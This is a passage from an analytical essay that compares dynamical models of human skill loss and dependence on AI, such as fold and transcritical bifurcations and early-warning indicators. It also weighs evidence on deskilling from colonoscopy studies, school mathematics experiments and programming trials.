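The harm also takes longer to show when the AI is better. In the model, AI assistance stops improving performance by the time the learner would have caught up with the AI working alone. Catching up takes someone with a starting skill of 0.4 0.7 time units if K is 0.5, about 11 if K is 0.9, and about 103 if K is 0.99.

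Whether this model applies to a hospital depends on who decides how much to delegate. If the software drafts every report regardless of how good the radiologists are, delegation (D) is fixed, and the department could lose nearly all its unaided skill without passing a tipping point. The feedback loop returns if managers give the software more of the work as the radiologists' skills decline.

#### AI that matches human skill

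In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han use a similar loop and add social pressure:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD].

Here α is the speed of learning, ε is a small ability to relearn from nothing, and δ is the pressure to copy other people's delegation. Independence and dependence are both stable while K is below 1, the level at which the AI matches full human capability. As K rises, the unstable threshold between them moves towards the independent state and reaches it at K = 1.

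An unstable equilibrium meets the equilibrium at independence in a transcritical bifurcation, after which complete dependence is the only stable state. Unlike the population in the earlier example, which declines smoothly, people move away from independence slowly at first and then become completely dependent.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people for 200 steps, with random events affecting each person. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. These falls are noise-induced tipping, since they happen before K reaches 1. The researchers place the critical level of K at about 0.85, where average skill falls most steeply. That figure probably also depends on the length of the simulation, since people with a small risk of tipping at each step are more likely to tip over more steps.

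To estimate K for real systems, they divided AI scores on professional and academic tests by expert human scores. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, which would mean AI reached the critical level in March 2023. They treated these ratios as upper bounds because tests may overstate competence at work. For example, a model that passes a medical licensing exam may not be able to do most of a radiologist's job.

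The dependent state is stable at every K, so making the AI slightly worse would not reverse the shift, but stopping delegation altogether would. With D held at zero, the first equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), which is positive whenever skill is below 1. Park and colleagues warn that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. They base this on the speed of relearning at zero skill, but relearning speeds up as skill returns. With ε at 0.01, it is about ten times faster at H = 0.1 than at H = 0.

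### Skill that is hard to rebuild

A threshold can also arise when people do not delegate more as they get worse. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, z, which people maintain by exploring: making their own diagnoses, testing alternatives and correcting mistakes. If s is the amount of exploration,

dz/dt = ηszⁿ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

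The first term is the rate at which exploration builds capacity, and η measures how effective exploration is. The second is the rate at which capacity decays when work becomes routine, and ρ sets how fast it decays. The exponent n, which Battu writes as γ, determines how much existing capacity helps build more.

Battu assumes increasing returns, with n greater than 1. If n is 2, a group that has lost half of a small capacity rebuilds only about a quarter as much from the same exploration. This could happen in a department that has lost its mentors and routines as well as its individual skills, because a junior learns less from an hour spent on a difficult scan when nobody can explain what they missed.

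In Battu's example, η = 4, ρ = 1, n = 2, and AI use, a, reduces exploration according to s = 0.85 − 0.6a. The table gives the stable capacity and the threshold below which capacity decays to zero.

| AI use | Exploration | Stable capacity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When AI use reaches 0.583, the stable state and the threshold meet and disappear in a fold bifurcation. Above that level, capacity decays towards zero from any starting point.

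The fold depends on n. If n is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, capacity falls smoothly to 0.25 at full AI use and returns to 0.96 when the AI is removed. Recovery is also smooth if n is between 0 and 1. Battu does not estimate n from data and describes the figures as illustrations.

The model has hysteresis, but in this example it is weaker than the word "collapse" suggests. Withdrawing the AI entirely restores capacity unless 95 percent of that capacity has already been lost. Partial withdrawal fails after a smaller loss, since reducing AI use to 0.4 restores capacity only if capacity is still above 0.20.

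A decline in capacity might also be hard to see, because familiar work could carry on as usual. Battu assumes that the chance of escaping an outdated routine falls exponentially as 1/z rises, where z is capacity. Halving capacity from 0.8 to 0.4 could therefore make escape about 12 times slower, depending on how hard the routine is to leave.

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) distinguishes the threshold for adopting AI from the threshold for giving it up. In its model, experts adopt AI once AI-assisted work earns more than expert work, no matter how quickly their skills would erode. People who already rely on AI return to unaided work only if someone who stops using it can regain enough skill before switching back to AI. The speed of relearning sets the threshold for giving AI up, so measuring how fast people forget would not show whether a department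 could return to unaided work.

### Knowledge that people share

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, look for a threshold in a community's shared knowledge. For example, a doctor needs general knowledge about disease and specific knowledge about the patient. Working through a hard case produces both, but the doctor's reward comes from helping the patient, and adding to general knowledge is a by-product.

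AI advice about a patient makes the doctor's own effort less worthwhile. When doctors make less effort, the community adds less to its general knowledge. Specific knowledge is less useful to people who lack general knowledge, so the next generation has even less reason to make an effort.

If X is the accuracy of general knowledge in one period, its accuracy in the next is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + cE)),

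where E is the community's total effort, c is how much each unit of effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Old knowledge becomes less accurate as the world changes, so the community has to keep learning to stay where it is.

Knowledge can collapse in this model only if effort responds very strongly to reward. The elasticity of effort, the percentage change in effort for each 1 percent change in reward, must be above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 percent cut in the reward for learning reduces effort by about 34 percent.

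The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge with the effort people actually make when knowledge is scarce. If X is small and halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. People's actual effort only halves at an elasticity of 2, so knowledge recovers, but it falls to an eighth at an elasticity of 6, so knowledge shrinks further.

When the elasticity is above 4, the community can settle at either plentiful general knowledge or none. As AI advice gets more accurate, the state with plentiful knowledge and the threshold below it converge and disappear, again in a fold. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the community always settles at a single positive level.

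Collapse requires an even stronger response if some general learning continues when effort falls. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the elasticity has to exceed 8 if contributions to general knowledge grow only with the square root of effort.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) appraise the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* and point out that nobody has measured this elasticity for AI. They expect it to vary between professions, because licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning even when the AI is good. They propose measuring contributions to shared repositories and documentation as AI assistants reach different firms at different times.

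Such a study would be useful, but it would not show whether a profession's elasticity is above or below the threshold of 4. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the original model's threshold applies to the response to reward. They also acknowledge that observed contributions would not directly give the model's parameter.

### A fold or a cycle

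Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, work with much broader abilities. Let F be fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems, and C crystallised knowledge, which people acquire through learning and experience. In simplified notation,

dF/dt = m₁ − r₁F + c₁C

dC/dt = m₂ − r₂C + c₂F.

The m terms are constant inputs, the r terms set how fast each ability declines, and the c terms set how much each ability supports the other. AI changes the r and c terms by amounts proportional to R⁴/(1 + R⁴), where R is AI capability divided by human capability. The effect is small while AI is much weaker than people and levels off once AI is much stronger.

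A fold occurs when AI sufficiently weakens c₂, the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. Knowledge falls, which then reduces reasoning. As both abilities fall, R rises and the AI's effect gets stronger, until the stable state disappears. If the AI's effect did not depend on how the AI compared with people, the equations would be linear, with a single equilibrium and no fold.

The required effect is large. If AI affects only c₂, the maximum reduction in c₂ must be at least 1.23 times its original value. A strong enough AI would therefore make c₂ negative, so that reasoning hinders people from acquiring knowledge. The required reduction also depends on m₂, because a weaker contribution from reasoning does less harm to knowledge that people maintain by other means.

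In another regime, AI makes knowledge suppress reasoning instead of supporting it, and also weakens the damping that returns reasoning to its usual level. More reasoning then builds knowledge, the extra knowledge reduces reasoning, and knowledge falls in turn. This repeating cycle arises through a Hopf bifurcation. In the worked example, each cycle takes 31.5 years, and fluid reasoning moves between 8.6 and 42.6 on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Even the top of that range is almost four standard deviations below average, so the example is best taken as a mathematical possibility, which is how Jolakoski and colleagues present it.

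### Objections to the models

#### AI can build skill

The collapses in these models occur only if AI replaces practice or weakens learning. Software can instead prompt users for their own diagnosis before it reveals an answer, or give them several explanations to test. Battu shows that with such designs, AI use increases exploration, which raises the stable capacity and lowers the threshold.

Jolakoski and colleagues find that when AI harms reasoning itself but strengthens its contribution to knowledge, the outcome depends on the ratio of benefit to harm, each measured as a fraction of the original term. If the benefit is smaller than the harm, both knowledge and reasoning decline. If it is between 1 and 1.89 times the harm, knowledge rises and reasoning falls. Above 1.89 times, both end up higher than they would without AI.

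Huang and Vishnoi consider a weaker form of the objection, in which people learn something by studying the AI's answers. Two stable states remain, but the lower one now has a skill of

K × b/(b + β),

where b is the strength of learning from AI. If K is 0.9 and b is twice β, that skill is 0.6. People in this state still delegate everything, but they might manage adequately during an outage, in which case they would not be dependent on AI in the sense used here.

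The objection is strong because it means that AI use alone can't show whether a tipping point exists. Two radiology departments could use the same software equally often, but if one required radiologists to do their own reading before seeing the software's draft, only the other might be at risk of reaching a tipping point.

#### Freed time can go to other skills

A radiologist who spends less time writing reports can spend more time advising surgeons. Park and colleagues tested this argument in a two-skill version of their model. When the AI was good only at the first skill and people put all the time they saved into the second, their average skill rose modestly above the baseline, but both skills collapsed once the AI was good at both.

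That result follows from assuming a fixed pair of skills. Kallel and El Louadi object to a similar restriction in the shared-knowledge model, which leaves out new kinds of competence that AI might create. They suggest that AI replaces recall and routine procedures more easily than the ability to frame a problem or judge a machine's answer. If AI keeps creating work that it can't do, the benefit could last much longer than in the two-skill model.

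Even so, people who gain new skills may still depend on AI for the old ones. A department might advise surgeons better than before and still be unable to write its reports when the software fails. The objection is stronger against the claim that the shift would be harmful than against the claim that it could happen.

#### Experienced people keep knowledge alive

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone in a generation is identical and stops learning for the same reason. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain several generations. Experienced people teach apprentices and check their work because they care about the apprentices or about their own reputations. Robbins compares these teachers to grandmothers, whose help sustained younger relatives during human evolution. Robbins argues that AI advice doesn't remove the teachers' reasons to contribute,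 so general knowledge never falls to zero.

The mathematics supports this part of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues had already shown that a steady inflow of knowledge from AI-generated data replaces the state of no knowledge with one of low knowledge, and Robbins notes that experienced people would have the same effect. Under Acemoglu and colleagues' equation, if everyone else stopped learning, an inflow equal to 1 percent of the maximum stock of knowledge each period would keep knowledge at about 10 percent of the maximum.

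But a small inflow only raises the low state, and it takes a larger one to remove the second stable state. The inflow also depends on a continuing supply of experienced people. In the imagined hospital, the older radiologists could protect the department for years, but when they retired, their replacements would be people who had mostly corrected drafts. Mixed generations may therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, unless the department keeps training new experts. Robbins recommends creating senior positions for evaluating and correcting AI output, which would help only if there were still people qualified to fill them.

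#### AI produces knowledge too

Kallel and El Louadi consider the weakest part of the shared-knowledge model to be its assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, for example, are available to every biologist. AI may also help a doctor publish a report on a difficult case, so that less effort contributes more to public knowledge. If these gains exceed the loss from reduced human effort, better AI increases general knowledge and the threshold may disappear.

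Acemoglu and colleagues accept that AI can create knowledge where there is an objective way to check it, as in games and formal proofs. Their conclusions hold as long as such knowledge is not a perfect substitute for what people learn. Even so, a worldwide collapse of knowledge seems unlikely in fields where AI makes its own discoveries. This matters less for an individual department, because knowledge that exists elsewhere doesn't enable a junior radiologist to read a scan unaided.

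Kallel and El Louadi also point to a long history of mistaken alarms about tools for thinking, going back to Socrates' warning that writing would weaken memory. They accept that AI differs from writing and printing because it can replace the reasoning itself, not just store the results. This history is a reason to demand evidence, but it doesn't show that this loop is weak.

### What the data support

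Park and colleagues fitted their model to skill loss in education, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation, using one data point for each. They calculated the rate of forgetting as

β = −ln(1 − loss)/time.

For colonoscopy, a 21 percent decline after 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 per week. A curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point, so the fit does not test the model. The inputs are also rough. In aviation, for instance, 38 percent of pilots failed certain tasks, and the researchers treated this as a 38 percent loss of skill.

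Their larger test used 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model explained 94.6 percent of the variation. But the researchers used each country's internet adoption as its level of delegation, instead of letting delegation respond to skill. With delegation set this way, their skill equation has only one stable state, like Huang and Vishnoi's. The good fit therefore can't support the threshold, because the test left out delegation's response to skill, which is the part of the model that produces the threshold.

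Park and colleagues concede that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the existence of two stable states or a critical threshold. The evidence for the shared-knowledge model has a similar gap. Kallel and El Louadi cite a fall of about a quarter in questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have been sharing less knowledge, or they may have moved the same discussions to private chats. Either way, the fall doesn't show that a loss of shared knowledge causes further loss.

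Battu proposes an experiment to test the premise more directly. Researchers would randomly assign teams to reach the same level of AI use either by increasing from nothing or by cutting back from heavy use, then test both groups on unfamiliar problems without AI. If performance depended only on current AI use, there would be no reason to suppose a second stable state. If the teams that had cut back did worse, the researchers would still have to follow them long enough to tell a lasting gap from a slow recovery.

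## What the indicators would show if the models were right

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park and colleagues draw on work by Scheffer and others to propose a way to anticipate their critical level of AI capability: monitoring skill in areas that depend on AI for critical slowing down and rising variance. They do not calculate how large the signal would be or how long it would take to detect, but their equations make this possible, as do those of Battu and of Huang and Vishnoi. The formulas for the return rates come from the three papers or follow from their equations. The variances, autocorrelations and waiting times below are new calculations based on those formulas, with small random shocks added. They show how well the indicators would work if each model were true.

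### Slower recovery in Battu's model

Battu's model has an ordinary fold, so it should suit the indicators best. Capacity, z, is the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and it falls as AI use, a, displaces exploration, s. When the exponent n is 2, the return rate at the stable capacity is

λ = ηsz(2z − 1),

where η measures how effectively exploration builds capacity. The factor in brackets reaches zero at z = 0.5, where the stable state meets the threshold. The table uses Battu's illustrative numbers, which put the fold at an AI use of 0.583, and assumes four tests per unit of time.

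| AI use | Distance left to the fold | Average capacity | Return rate | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.95 | 2.94 | ×1 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 57% | 0.88 | 1.86 | ×1.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.67 | ×4.4 | 0.85 |
| 0.55 | 6% | 0.64 | 0.37 | ×8 | 0.91 |
| 0.58 | 0.6% | 0.54 | 0.10 | ×30 | 0.98 |

Both indicators rise all the way to the fold, as the theory predicts. Most of the rise comes late, and nobody is likely to observe the last row. Suppose shocks give capacity a standard deviation of 5 points (0.05) without AI. When AI use reaches 0.55, the standard deviation is 14 points, and the threshold is only two standard deviations below the average. An ordinary bad spell could then tip the department before it reaches the fold.

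### How many tests it would take

An autocorrelation calculated from n tests has a standard error of about √((1 − r²)/n), where r is the true value. The difference between 0.48 and 0.63 equals two standard errors when each of the two periods contains about 250 tests. If the model's time unit is a year, that is 62 years of quarterly tests at the lower level of AI use and another 62 at the higher one. Even then, the measured difference would fall below two standard errors about half the time. To detect the difference four times out of five, researchers would need roughly twice as many tests.

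Variance needs somewhat fewer tests, roughly 150 in each period, but it can also rise because the shocks have become stronger. Waiting for a larger rise in autocorrelation reduces the number further. About 30 tests, or nearly eight years, are enough to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0.48 from one of 0.85, but by then only 14 percent of the distance to the fold is left.

Testing more often would shorten the 62 years only to about 40 with monthly tests and about 34 with weekly tests. Even continuous, perfectly accurate testing would take about 33 years, because the limit comes from the number of separate disturbances and recoveries in the record, which finer measurement does not increase.

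Battu does not say how long a unit of time is. A year is a reasonable guess for a skill that fades quickly. In the example, capacity decays at a rate of 1 per time unit when exploration stops, and Park and colleagues derived a forgetting rate for colonoscopy of 0.02 per week, or about 1 per year. Their rate for pilots is 0.002 per month. If relearning were slower in the same proportion, one time unit would last about 42 years, and the minimum of 33 units would become nearly 1,400 years. The indicators are therefore least practical for the skills that fade most slowly.

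A hospital group could save time by pooling test results from its departments. In principle, 25 similar departments could supply 250 tests in two and a half years. But each department would contribute only ten tests, and autocorrelation estimates from such short records tend to be too low. Autocorrelations of 0.48 and 0.63 would produce average estimates of about 0.24 and 0.34, shrinking the gap between them by almost a third. To make up for this, the group would need about 50 departments, all with similar AI use and mostly independent disturbances.

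#### The average falls first

Average capacity, a simpler measure than autocorrelation, would reveal the decline much sooner. It falls from 0.95 to 0.88 between the first two rows of the table. With the same 5-point standard deviation as before, about 17 tests in each period, or just over four years, would be enough for that drop to equal two standard errors. Autocorrelation would need fewer tests than the average only if the standard deviation without AI were greater than about 19 points, which is hard to imagine when capacity averages 95 out of a possible 100.

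This comparison assumes that every test measures capacity exactly and is equally difficult. If the tests got harder, the average score would fall even if capacity had not, while autocorrelation might stay the same. But keeping the tests comparable would be easier than waiting 62 years.

### The same signal without a tipping point

The indicators would be worth their cost if they revealed something that the average could not, such as whether a threshold lay ahead. Battu's fold disappears when n is 1, so the model offers a direct check. With the other numbers unchanged, the return rate becomes

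λ = 5s − 1.

The rate at which capacity recovers from small disturbances falls from 3.25 per year without AI to 0.25 at full AI use. As a result, variance grows thirteenfold and quarterly autocorrelation rises from 0.44 to 0.94. Both increases are standard early warning signs of a tipping point, yet capacity declines smoothly and comes back when the AI is withdrawn.

An autocorrelation of 0.85 occurs at an AI use of 0.50 in the version with a fold, shortly before collapse. It also occurs in the version without a fold, at an AI use of 0.86, but no collapse follows. A manager who did not know n therefore could not tell which version applied.

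The shape of the rise does differ. As AI use increases, the return rate falls in a straight line if there is no fold and ever more steeply if there is one. But distinguishing a curve from a straight line takes more data than detecting a fall. Battu proposes comparing teams that reach the same level of AI use from opposite directions, which tests directly for the second stable state.

### When delegation slows down instead of skill

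In the model by Park and colleagues, the variable that slows down is not the one they propose to monitor. Near the independent state, where skill is full and nobody delegates, a small rise in delegation dies away at the rate

γ(1 − K),

where K is AI capability relative to full human capability and γ is how strongly delegation responds to the gap between them. Skill recovers from its own disturbances at a rate of α(1 + ε), which depends on how fast people learn and not on K. As AI improves, people take longer to give up a temporary habit of delegating, but someone who is rusty after a long holiday regains their skill as quickly as ever.

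Slower recovery in delegation can still affect skill indirectly, because people forget while they delegate, but the effect is weakened. With the rates of learning and forgetting that Park and colleagues fitted to school mathematics, a slow rise of 10 percentage points in delegation lowers skill by about 3 points. The variance that slow swings in delegation add to skill is therefore only about 9 percent of the variance of the swings themselves. Skill scores also vary for every other reason that affects them, from staff turnover to errors in the test. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analysed this problem, in which a stable component hides a slowing one until late.

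Monitoring delegation would avoid the dilution, but it would not give the right warning level. The critical level in the simulations is a K of about 0.85, where delegation still dies away about a third as fast as it does at GPT-3.5's K of 0.57. Someone who extrapolated this return rate to zero would expect the collapse only at K = 1, after random events had already caused it.

The return rate also doesn't depend on social pressure to delegate. Copying other people has little effect when hardly anyone delegates, but it helps determine how large a surge in delegation the group can recover from. Suppose that γ is 1, K is 0.85 and everyone still has full skill. A surge then sustains itself once it exceeds 30 percent of tasks if the strength of social pressure, δ, is 0.5, or 15 percent if δ is 1. Two departments with these values of δ could recover equally quickly from small surges, even though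 one has a threshold half as high as the other's.

Park and colleagues use benchmark scores to calculate a K of 0.94 for the leading models of mid-2024 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Both values are above the critical level in their model, so there may be no approach to the tipping point left to monitor. But both are upper bounds, so a department would need to estimate K from the tasks it actually delegates.

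#### A resilient state that never disappears

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, delegation near the independent state returns to that state at a rate of γ(1 − K)², where K is the AI's skill. (This follows from their general formula, although their proof swaps the values for the two stable states.) The table compares this rate with the most that a learner exactly as skilled as the AI can delegate at the start and still become independent. As before, β, the strength of forgetting, is 2.

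| AI skill, K | Time for a surge in delegation to fade | Delegation limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | ×6 | 11% |
| 0.9 | ×25 | 5% |

Delegation gives a strong signal here, even though the independent state remains stable until the AI is perfect. The signal reflects a real loss of resilience, because the delegation limit falls and smaller disturbances can lead to dependence. But it can't predict when a tipping point will come, since there is no fold before K reaches 1.

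Skill is a poor indicator in this model for a different reason. Recovery is always slow near full skill, whatever the AI can do. Without any delegation, the gap between a learner's skill and full skill shrinks at a rate roughly proportional to its square. The gap takes about 11 time units to shrink from 10 points to 5, and about 21 more to shrink from 5 to 2.5. Repeated tests of an expert would therefore be highly autocorrelated even if the AI were useless, so high autocorrelation would provide no information about the risk of dependence.

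In these calculations, the best measurement depends on the model. For Battu's model, it is average unaided performance on unfamiliar problems. For the other two, it is how quickly delegation falls back after a temporary rise, such as a busy month in which staff hand more work to the software. A department that does not know which model fits would have to record both.

However, neither delegation model describes a department that already uses AI routinely. The return rates apply only close to the independent state, in which nobody delegates. If the software drafts 40 percent of reports, the department is either moving towards one of the stable states or held in place by a rule that the equations leave out. Fluctuations around its current position would not measure the stability of the independent state, and the usual indicators would have no clear meaning.

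### Fitting the model instead

Huang and Vishnoi propose another way to use such records. Researchers would estimate a learner's skill, the share of tasks the learner delegates and the AI's skill in successive periods. From the changes between periods, they would calculate how fast the learner forgets and how strongly delegation responds to performance. They would then use the fitted equations to find the boundary between the two outcomes, and predict which one to expect from the learner's current position.

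The paper illustrates this with invented data for four periods of 50 tasks each. Delegation rises from 20 to 38 percent, the learner's unaided skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the AI's skill is 0.80. Under the fitted boundary, a learner with a skill of 0.80 can delegate only about 10 percent of tasks without heading for dependence, and a weaker learner can delegate no more than that. The learner in the example is weaker and delegates at least 20 percent, and so is heading for dependence.

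The method uses four periods, far fewer than the indicators need, and can be applied to people who already use AI. But its estimates would be noisy. In the invented example, the learner does 40 tasks unaided in the first period. If each task is marked only right or wrong, the skill estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, while skill falls by only 0.02 to 0.04 from one period to the next. Finer marking would reduce the error. The trend in the example is also obvious without the model, since delegation rises and skill falls in every period.

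A more serious limitation is that the fitted equations always contain two stable states, so they will place every learner on one side of a boundary even if no boundary exists. Similarly, some methods for the Atlantic circulation gave a collapse date for a system that could not collapse. Huang and Vishnoi say it would count against the mechanism if the side on which learners were placed did not predict their later unaided performance, or if better AI did not move the boundary as expected. Researchers should test both predictions before anyone uses the boundary as a warning.

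### AI use is changing too fast

All the calculations of variance and autocorrelation assume that conditions change slowly. For Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, this means that shocks must fade much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than outside conditions change. They measure the time scale of outside change by dividing the distance left to the threshold by the speed of approach, which gives the time left if the speed stays the same.

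Both requirements are hard to meet in Battu's example. If the time unit is a year, capacity without AI recovers with a characteristic time of about four months, so shocks should last no more than a few weeks. A staff shortage that lasts all winter would be too long.

The second requirement gets stricter as the fold approaches. Clarke and colleagues found that the response time can be at most one-tenth of the time over which conditions change. Under this limit, AI use in Battu's example could rise by at most 17 percentage points a year at the start, 6 points a year when AI use is 0.25, and about half a point a year when it is 0.50. A hospital that buys new reporting software could raise its AI use by more than 17 points in a week.

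Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led under 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

If this share were the AI use in Battu's example, it would be rising at about 50 points a year, more than eight times the limit at that level. The fold would be about eight months away, and capacity would take almost seven months to mostly recover from a disturbance. A quarterly test would produce two or three more results before the fold. The comparison is rough, because AI can lead a project without displacing exploration, and an AI company adopts its own tools faster than a hospital would. But even a tenth of that speed would be close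 to the limit in August and above it soon afterwards.

In the other two models, delegation is part of the system rather than an outside condition. A jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent would then be the system's response to better AI. That response might be ordinary adoption or the start of the shift that the indicators were supposed to precede.

#### The technology itself

The outside condition in those models is how capable the AI is, and this too has been changing quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), which reports on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, says that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone doubles about every four months. It earlier doubled about every seven months. At the faster pace, that length grows by 68 percent between a radiologist's quarterly tests, and eight years of tests would span 24 doublings. The trend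 is unlikely to last that long, but the tests would still probably not all describe people working under similar conditions.

AI capabilities have also been improving faster, which undermines any forecast that assumes a steady pace. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that its index of AI capabilities has risen 90 percent faster since April 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more recent estimate. According to Globaia's summary, METR, an independent evaluator, thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the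 evidence that METR found most informative.

K in a particular job differs from general capability, and it can stay constant for months between software releases and then jump. In the model by Park and colleagues, switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would immediately cut delegation's return rate by two thirds. A monitor could compare recovery before and after the switch, but recovery would not have slowed gradually beforehand. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they hold K fixed, and expect that letting it grow would probably speed up the move into dependence.

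#### What a sudden jump would look like

Suppose a department in Battu's example goes from no AI to an AI use of 0.70 overnight. The jump takes it past the fold, and its capacity starts to fall towards zero. Until that day, its capacity was 0.95 and its quarterly autocorrelation was 0.48, the values of a healthy department. No indicator could have given a warning, because recovery had not slowed.

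The fall takes years. If the time unit is a year, capacity drops to about 0.70 after one year and 0.50 after three. Cutting AI use back to 0.40 would still restore most of the lost capacity at any time in roughly the first eight years, and withdrawing the AI completely would do so for about 11 years. These times depend on illustrative numbers and would be shorter for a skill that fades faster. But a department that tested its staff on unfamiliar cases without AI and tracked their average score would see a loss of 25 points within a year, with several years left to reverse it.

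## Measuring expertise, error detection and deference

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which hospitals routinely measure something close to skill, usually with the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. AI software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Where doctors have the software only on some days, their detection rate on the other days measures their unaided performance.

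### Expertise

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

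The patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, raising the number of examinations from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found the decline, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the rate before the AI was introduced. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, either the software did not make up for what the doctors had lost, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

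Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the colonoscope, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors who work with AI may shift their attention from scanning each frame to other parts of the job. In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

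Newer studies have not found the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before, 31.5 percent during and 30.0 percent after. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding one afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. A temporary loss remains possible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped.

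A three-year study of more than 4,700 examinations by Okumura and colleagues, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline in performance when AI was not used. However, the study covered only one centre, and the team included the software's developers. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among doctors who had trained with AI, but included only six doctors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sums up the field evidence for deskilling as "one contested observational study", a template from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

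#### Experiments in schools and programming

Experiments avoid the problem of changing patients because researchers randomly assign who gets the AI. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high school students different help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group during practice but 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Those with a guided tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, scored 127 percent higher during practice and about the same as the control group on the exam.

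The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in one Turkish school in autumn 2023 (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The ordinary chatbot was right only 51 percent of the time, whereas the researchers had given the guided tutor the correct solutions. Some of the 17 percent loss may therefore have come from copying wrong answers rather than from a lack of practice.

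Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, avoided this problem by giving their AI the right answers to a series of fraction problems. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, they removed the AI without warning before the last three problems. People who had used it solved 71 percent of these problems and skipped 10 percent, while the control group solved 77 percent and skipped 7 percent. Half of the six-point gap in problems solved came from extra skipping and half from extra mistakes, although the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Participants knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so skipping probably shows unwillingness more than inability.

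The session lasted about 15 minutes, too short a time for people to forget fractions. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between disengagement, which comes and goes within minutes or hours, and loss of competence, which takes weeks to years. An unaided test score reflects both. A department's monthly scores could become more erratic because staff resented the test, even if their skill recovered from disruptions as quickly as ever. Recording skipped and hurried answers separately would help distinguish disengagement from lost competence.

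In programming, the clearest result is about people failing to gain skills. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz about what they had learned, compared with 67 percent for those without one. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors.

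### Error detection

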